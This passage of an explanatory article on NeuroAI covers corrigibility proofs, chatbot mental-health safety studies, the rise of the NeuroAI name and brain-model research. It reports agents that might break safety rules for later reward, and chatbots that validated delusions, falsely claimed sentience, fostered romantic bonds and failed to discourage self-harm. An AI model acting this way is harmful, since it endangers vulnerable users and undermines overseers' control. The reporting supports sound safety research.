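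The bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten steps, the sum is about 1.1 billion, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative. The multi-step guarantee of benefit to people is even weaker because, as stated, it holds only if every safe situation yields the maximum task reward and there is no error.

One LessWrong reader raised this difficulty without doing the arithmetic, arguing that an agent maximising expected results for its priorities in strict order would never get past the first unless it was short-sighted and certain about the immediate outcome. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are one-step checks, which the agent can satisfy without predicting the future, and that only the task requires looking ahead. The reader accepted this in theory but thought it would be hard to make a real AI system short-sighted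 in the right way. The condition on $\gamma$ supports the reader, because the agent in the theorem also adds up its safety scores over time. If it valued the future more, it might break a rule now to score better later.

Another reader wanted "don't kill all the humans" in the core, since dead people can't correct anything. Nayebi answered that it could be one of the goals the low-impact objective protects. When the reader objected that this ranked it fourth, Nayebi said it could move up to second, but would outrank the task even in fourth place. Much therefore depends on which goals a designer puts into that objective, and the proofs don't specify them.

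### What nobody can check

The guarantees also assume that nobody tampers with the objectives. If an attacker might have rewritten the agent, someone has to check it again, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can do this for every possible agent. For any computer program, one could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. People may still be able to verify particular agents that they designed to be easy to check.

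Checking a limited number of steps is more promising. Nayebi argues that this is possible in a reasonable time without revealing the agent's inner workings to the checker. But he states the result for a failure probability of exactly zero, and a limited number of test runs can't by themselves distinguish zero from a very small probability.

The 2025 paper contains no experiments. In the conference slides, Nayebi described a plan for a corrigible coding or web agent. It would use a classifier to decide which actions don't need approval, because users would not want an assistant that always waits. But the top-ranked objective would then depend on a classifier that can be wrong.

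In June 2026 Nayebi's group, the NeuroAgents Lab, announced ROGUE, a preprint on misaligned behaviour in agents during ordinary computer use. Nayebi has also written a paper on how capable AI must become before its profits could fund a universal basic income, a threshold that rises with the cost of alignment.

### Chatbots as therapists

Haber's safety work starts from products people already use. He was a senior author of *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether large language models could replace human therapists. The researchers reviewed ten clinical guidelines and training manuals, identified 17 features of good care and tested models on several of them.

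To measure stigma, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o and four Llama models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles. They asked questions from an established American survey, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. No model gave stigmatising answers about people with everyday troubles. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a client.

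In the other experiment, which was closer to therapy, the researchers wrote ten messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and used them both alone and inserted into transcripts of real therapy sessions. The models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, even with instructions based on the clinical guidelines, while sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. The models handled mania well but delusions badly. For example, no model told a person who believed they were dead that they were alive.

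Five commercial therapy bots did worse. About half of their answers were appropriate, but the researchers had only ten answers from each. Ten messages are also a narrow basis for judging a therapist, and all the models date from April 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence that those models were unsafe as replacements for therapists. It provides little evidence on whether a chatbot could help a therapist, a use Moore and colleagues leave open.

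### Delusional spirals

The follow-up studies used real conversations instead of invented messages. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and on a sample its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

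After either side expressed romantic interest in a message, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. Romantic talk may keep people engaged, but people who are already deeply engaged may be more likely to talk that way. The sample can't show how common such spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed.

In a Stanford University (2026) news article, the researchers urged lawmakers to treat alignment as a public-health issue. Haber called delusional spirals "one particularly acute consequence" of releasing helpful assistants. He and Nayebi use "alignment" for different problems. Nayebi studies whether people could keep control of a very capable agent, while Haber's group studies systems that are too accommodating to their users.

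By August 2026 the group had turned the conversations into a test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users, had newer models write the next reply at each point, and used another model to score the replies for 16 behaviours. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of the replies scored for it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

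Much of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They picked conversations that had gone badly, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o, which generated most of the original replies, had a rate of 50.3% when they ran it again. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large, and it is a fairer measure of progress.

Progress was uneven across models. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user, or claimed a unique connection, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some behaviour also got worse in long conversations: when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A safety test that uses only short conversations would not detect this increase. The group is still collecting cases through SPIRALS, a Stanford project where people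 can donate their transcripts.

### How much of this came from the lab?

Very little in Nayebi's alignment papers can be traced to Yamins, and neither the agreement paper nor the corrigibility paper cites him. Nayebi worked in theoretical computer science and logic before neuroscience, and his alignment papers seem to return to those subjects. The agreement paper builds on work by Aumann, Aaronson, Hellman and Samet, and Nayebi thanks Aaronson for early discussions about AI safety. The corrigibility paper takes its requirements from Soares and colleagues and its game from other AI safety researchers.

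The three chatbot studies don't use any model of the brain or the curious agents from Haber's earlier work, though that work might seem a more natural route to safety, since an agent that seeks out surprises could do damage. Their methods come from psychiatry, psychology and research on how people use computers, and their first author is Jared Moore, not Haber. The lab gave both men experience with neural networks and a start in academic research, which probably helped, but many other labs would have helped in the same way.

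In public, Yamins has argued for brain models mainly on medical grounds. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, an episode of a Stanford podcast hosted by Weiler, he said that a digital model of the human brain could help researchers predict the effects of psychiatric drugs and decide where to aim magnetic stimulation for depression. He contrasted this with "a kind of direct AI goal". His remarks there don't show what he thinks about the risks of AI.

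## How did NeuroAI become the name of a field?

Researchers had traded ideas between neuroscience and AI for decades before anyone called the combination NeuroAI. In *NeuroAI*, a November 2024 essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory wrote that the word was "almost unheard of until about five years ago", which would date its rise to around 2019.

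Yamins's lab was probably an early user of the name "NeuroAI". It opened in September 2016 and goes by Stanford NeuroAILab on its website, though it isn't clear when it adopted the short name. Several people could have come up with such an obvious contraction independently, so early use at Stanford wouldn't explain why everyone else adopted it.

### How the name spread

The biggest push came from a 2022 white paper with 27 authors, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. In it, Zador, Escola and colleagues called NeuroAI an "emerging field" and asked for large investments in it and for a new generation of researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI. The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, but not Yamins. DiCarlo and Ganguli, who are both close to his lab,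 helped promote the name as co-authors, but the lab itself deserves little credit for the campaign.

Yamins had a larger part in the ideas. In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues, Yamins among them, published *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They proposed describing brain circuits by their objectives, learning rules and architectures, which are essentially the three choices in Yamins and DiCarlo's 2016 review. Several of Richards's co-authors, including Bengio and Ganguli, later signed the white paper.

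DiCarlo's group at MIT spread the approach in a more practical way, through a public benchmark called Brain-Score. Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and colleagues, again including Yamins, released it in 2018. It ranks neural networks by how well they predict recordings from the ventral visual stream and how closely their object recognition matches that of primates. Anyone can submit a network, so researchers can test a model without recording from monkeys themselves. Schrimpf and colleagues also found that the correlation Yamins reported in 2014 between accuracy and brain prediction had weakened. Among networks that were already good at ImageNet, further gains in accuracy brought little improvement in the brain scores.

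By 2024 the name was on courses, panels and government workshops:

- Columbia University researchers used it to present a new institute for artificial and natural intelligence, with money from the US National Science Foundation. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Neuroscience + Artificial Intelligence = NeuroAI*, some of them also helped Xaq Pitkow of Carnegie Mellon University develop a NeuroAI summer course for Neuromatch Academy, which teaches students around the world.
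- COSYNE, a neuroscience conference that Zador co-founded, held a panel on "neuro-AI". In the recording, Brain Inspired's *BI 187*, the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow says that he doesn't work on neuro-AI and had misread the invitation.
- In November 2024 the US National Institutes of Health held a two-day workshop. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Summary* counts 193 people in the room and 1,749 online.

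Yamins's own Stanford course doesn't have the word in its title.

### What the name covers

In his essay for The Transmitter, Zador treats AI models of the brain and brain-inspired AI as two research programmes under one name. He notes that people often leave out a third activity, using AI to analyse neuroscience data. DeepLabCut, for example, is a program that tracks how animals move. It helps neuroscientists, but in much the same way AI helps researchers in any other field.

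The Stanford lab's two founding hypotheses cover both using AI to model the brain and using the brain as a source of ideas for AI. In practice, Yamins and his trainees have contributed most to the first, whereas the people who campaigned for the name "NeuroAI" mostly wanted the second.

The white paper's central proposal, the embodied Turing test, belongs to the latter. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. Zador and colleagues propose building an artificial animal, as a robot or a simulation, and comparing its behaviour with the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Each species has its own test, so researchers could start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates.

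The argument for starting with animals is that movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought evolved in very little time. If movement and perception are the hard part, an AI system with a mouse's abilities would be most of the way to human intelligence. This argument now looks weak in one respect, because language models became good at law exams and programming without first learning to do anything a mouse can do, but it may still hold for robots.

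Zador and colleagues also wanted to learn from the brain's efficiency. They put the energy used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours and the human brain's power at about 20 watts. That much energy could run a brain for about 5,700 years. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which did much of the brain's "training" in advance.

### Does AI still need neuroscience?

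After a National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, Zador, Fellous and colleagues wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which again made the case for the brain as a source of ideas. They defined NeuroAI as "neuroscience-informed artificial intelligence", leaving out the term's other meaning, and listed three things they think current AI lacks.

The first is physical skill. Engineers usually design a robot's body and its controller separately, whereas an animal's body and brain evolved together, and its springy tendons do some of what a robot's controller has to do. The second is learning after deployment. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but the brain has a fast memory system, the hippocampus, which records single experiences and replays them during sleep to a slower system, the neocortex. The third is energy and data efficiency, for which they recommend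 chips that, like neurons, compute only when something happens.

They acknowledge that engineers have ways to handle the memory problem, such as letting a model look things up or giving it a much longer context, but call these workarounds. That may be a fair description, but if the workarounds keep improving, they may be all that users need.

They argue that the big advances in AI came from academic neuroscience and that industry only scaled them up. This argument fits convolutional networks well but fits transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, poorly. *NeuroAI and Beyond* traces the transformer's attention mechanism to a principle of the cortex, but the white paper four years earlier had called the inspiration loose. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, which also published Zador's history, argues instead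 that transformers are strikingly unlike brains and that AI will probably continue to move away from neuroscience.

The Transmitter published two more pieces on the question in October 2026. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis, found that the connection between the two fields is real and gaining momentum. The analysis can't settle the dispute by itself, because neuroscientists who adopt AI methods also add citations. A day later, in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, who co-wrote the white paper, discussed how the relationship has changed and what each field could still gain from the other. Sussillo spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford.

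### Could neuroscience make AI safer?

Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist behind the xcorr blog, and colleagues including Zador extended the idea to safety in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Their argument starts with humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, who mostly cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate with each other. If these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning rules, engineers might be able to copy them.

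Mineault and colleagues evaluate seven proposals. Four involve copying the brain at different levels: how its senses represent the world, how a whole animal behaves in its body, how its cells work in biophysical detail, and how its cognitive abilities fit together. Another is to fine-tune existing AI systems on brain recordings. The sixth is to infer the brain's reward functions, the signals that make people want some things and avoid others, and the seventh is to use neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks.

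The last of these looks the most practical because it doesn't require new brain data, and a researcher can record or switch off any unit in an artificial network, which nobody can do in a brain. Copying the senses could plausibly help with adversarial images, where tiny changes that people don't notice cause a network to misclassify a picture. But such errors are only a small part of AI safety.

The bigger difficulty is that brains aren't reliably safe. People lie, fight wars and abuse power, so engineers would have to copy the cooperative parts without the rest. Nobody knows whether that's possible. Collecting brain data is also slow, while AI systems change every few months. And a better understanding of intelligence could make AI more capable before it makes AI safer.

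*What AI can learn from hunger*, an essay in The Transmitter, offers a version of the reward proposal in which a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system. This resembles Nayebi's short list of ranked objectives, although his list came from work on corrigibility rather than biology. In humans this control is incomplete, since people go on hunger strikes and use contraception.

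### Does predicting the brain explain it?

Critics of AI as a model of the brain have concentrated on its main measure of success, which is how well it predicts neural responses. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network can predict these responses well without working like the brain at all.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models on controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time, because a network can predict brain activity while relying on different features. Suppose a brain recognises elephants by their shape and a network recognises them by their skin. Ordinary photographs of elephants show both features, so both systems respond and the network's activity will predict the brain's. But when shown a cat with elephant skin, people tend to call it a cat, while standard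 networks trained on ImageNet tend to call it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues also list many findings from psychology that the networks fail to reproduce.

This is a serious problem for the 2014 study and its successors. Yamins and colleagues put objects on unrelated backgrounds, which stopped networks from using the background as a clue, but they didn't separate an object's shape from its surface. But a model that passes a controlled experiment on simple shapes may not apply to real scenes, so a good model has to handle both.

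Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia, has worked on a way to combine them, which he discussed in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). If two models do equally well on ordinary photographs, researchers can generate images on which the models disagree and show them to people to see which model was right. For the elephant problem, this would automatically produce something like the cat with elephant skin.

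Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Nayebi proposed a stricter standard in 2025, the NeuroAI Turing Test. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. A model therefore has to match both behaviour and internal activity as closely as one individual matches another. If $s(A, B)$ is some measure of how similar the activity in $A$ is to the activity in $B$, a model $M$ passes the internal half of the test when its scores

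$$s(M, B_i)$$

against real brains $B_i$ are statistically indistinguishable from the scores $s(B_j, B_i)$ between pairs of real brains. This turns the animal-to-animal ceiling that Nayebi described to Middlebrooks into a pass mark.

The test sets a clear target, but Bowers's objection still applies. If all the images are ordinary photographs, a network that relies on texture might match a monkey's brain as well as a second monkey's brain does. The result depends on the images and the similarity measure, and the researcher chooses both.

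*Model–Brain Comparison Using Inter-Animal Transforms* (2025), by Imran Thobani, Nayebi, Yamins and colleagues, addresses how to measure a model's similarity to the brain. Linear regression may be too flexible, since Margalit found that it failed to distinguish his topographic network from networks without any layout. Thobani and colleagues first look for the strictest class of functions that can still accurately convert one animal's responses into another's. They then use only functions from that class to compare the model with the brain, testing both from model to brain and from brain to model. Testing from brain to model matters because a model might contain everything in the brain along with a great deal that the brain lacks, and ordinary regression from model to brain would not detect the excess.

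They tested this method on a population of artificial networks, on mice and on humans. The functions gave accurate predictions and distinguished one brain area from another, so a stricter comparison didn't have to make predictions worse. The method also favoured topographic networks like Margalit's. This is the better of the two replies because it makes success harder in a way that follows from the biology. It still can't detect differences that the chosen images don't reveal.

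### Training on the brain itself

On 2 November 2026 Stanford announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which moves further from goal-driven modelling than any of these proposals. Researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). They want to train a foundation model, a large network that others can adapt to many uses, on the recordings. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project, but Stanford hasn't disclosed how much.

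Yamins and Grill-Spector, Margalit's co-adviser, are both taking part in the project. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), Yamins said the aim was to work out where to intervene in a brain to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one. At the time, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

The project consists of ten campaigns, each covering a different part of mental life. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They do this once in a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which locates activity to about a millimetre, and once in a helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond timing. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model required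 to match both kinds of recording will reach a finer resolution than either, comparable to electrodes inside the brain. This is ambitious because a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of activity among them could produce the same two signals. Only recordings from inside the brain could show whether the model's pattern was the right one.

In goal-driven modelling, researchers train a network on a task and use brain recordings only afterwards. In the new approach, they train the network on the recordings. This is an advantage for parts of the brain whose task nobody can specify. For example, researchers can train a network to recognise objects, but it's much less clear what task would produce a model of mood.

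The drawback is that good predictions become weaker evidence about why neurons behave as they do. The 2014 network's fit suggested that object recognition was part of the reason neurons in IT respond as they do. A network trained on those neurons' responses might predict them just as well without suggesting any reason for them. The Stanford team still draws on the lab's earlier work, though, and lists Bear's counterfactual world modelling among the project's main technologies.

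Other groups are taking the same approach. In March 2026, Meta released a model of how the human brain responds to complex stimuli, which it described in *Introducing TRIBE v2*. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a compromise called brain-tuning, which adjusts an ordinary language model to resemble recorded brain activity.

In *Noema*, Adeli (2026), a member of the Stanford consortium, describes an early example of such a model, a network trained separately on two existing sets of 7-tesla recordings. The network can predict the brain's response to an image or fill in missing activity, and a researcher can alter the predicted activity in one region and see how the others change. These simulated changes matched correlations between real brain regions better than a simple linear model's did. But correlations don't show what would happen if someone actually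 stimulated a region, which is what Yamins wants to know.

Even a model that gets the stimulation right might not help anyone understand the brain. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, warn that foundation models' success at predicting neural data is not yet an explanation. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* illustrates the concern with Newton's laws, which are short enough to use when explaining to a child why you spin faster on a chair when you pull in your arms. A network with a huge number of parameters may not have an explanation that short. Doctors could still use such a network, just as they use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

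On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington. Mesa (2026) reported in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* that they discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, the case for including the body is that nervous systems evolved together with the bodies they control, so a brain in a jar is the wrong thing to model. This criticism applies to most goal-driven models of vision, which receive pictures and never move. It also partly applies to the Stanford project, where people have to lie still in the MRI scanner but can move more naturally in the helmet.
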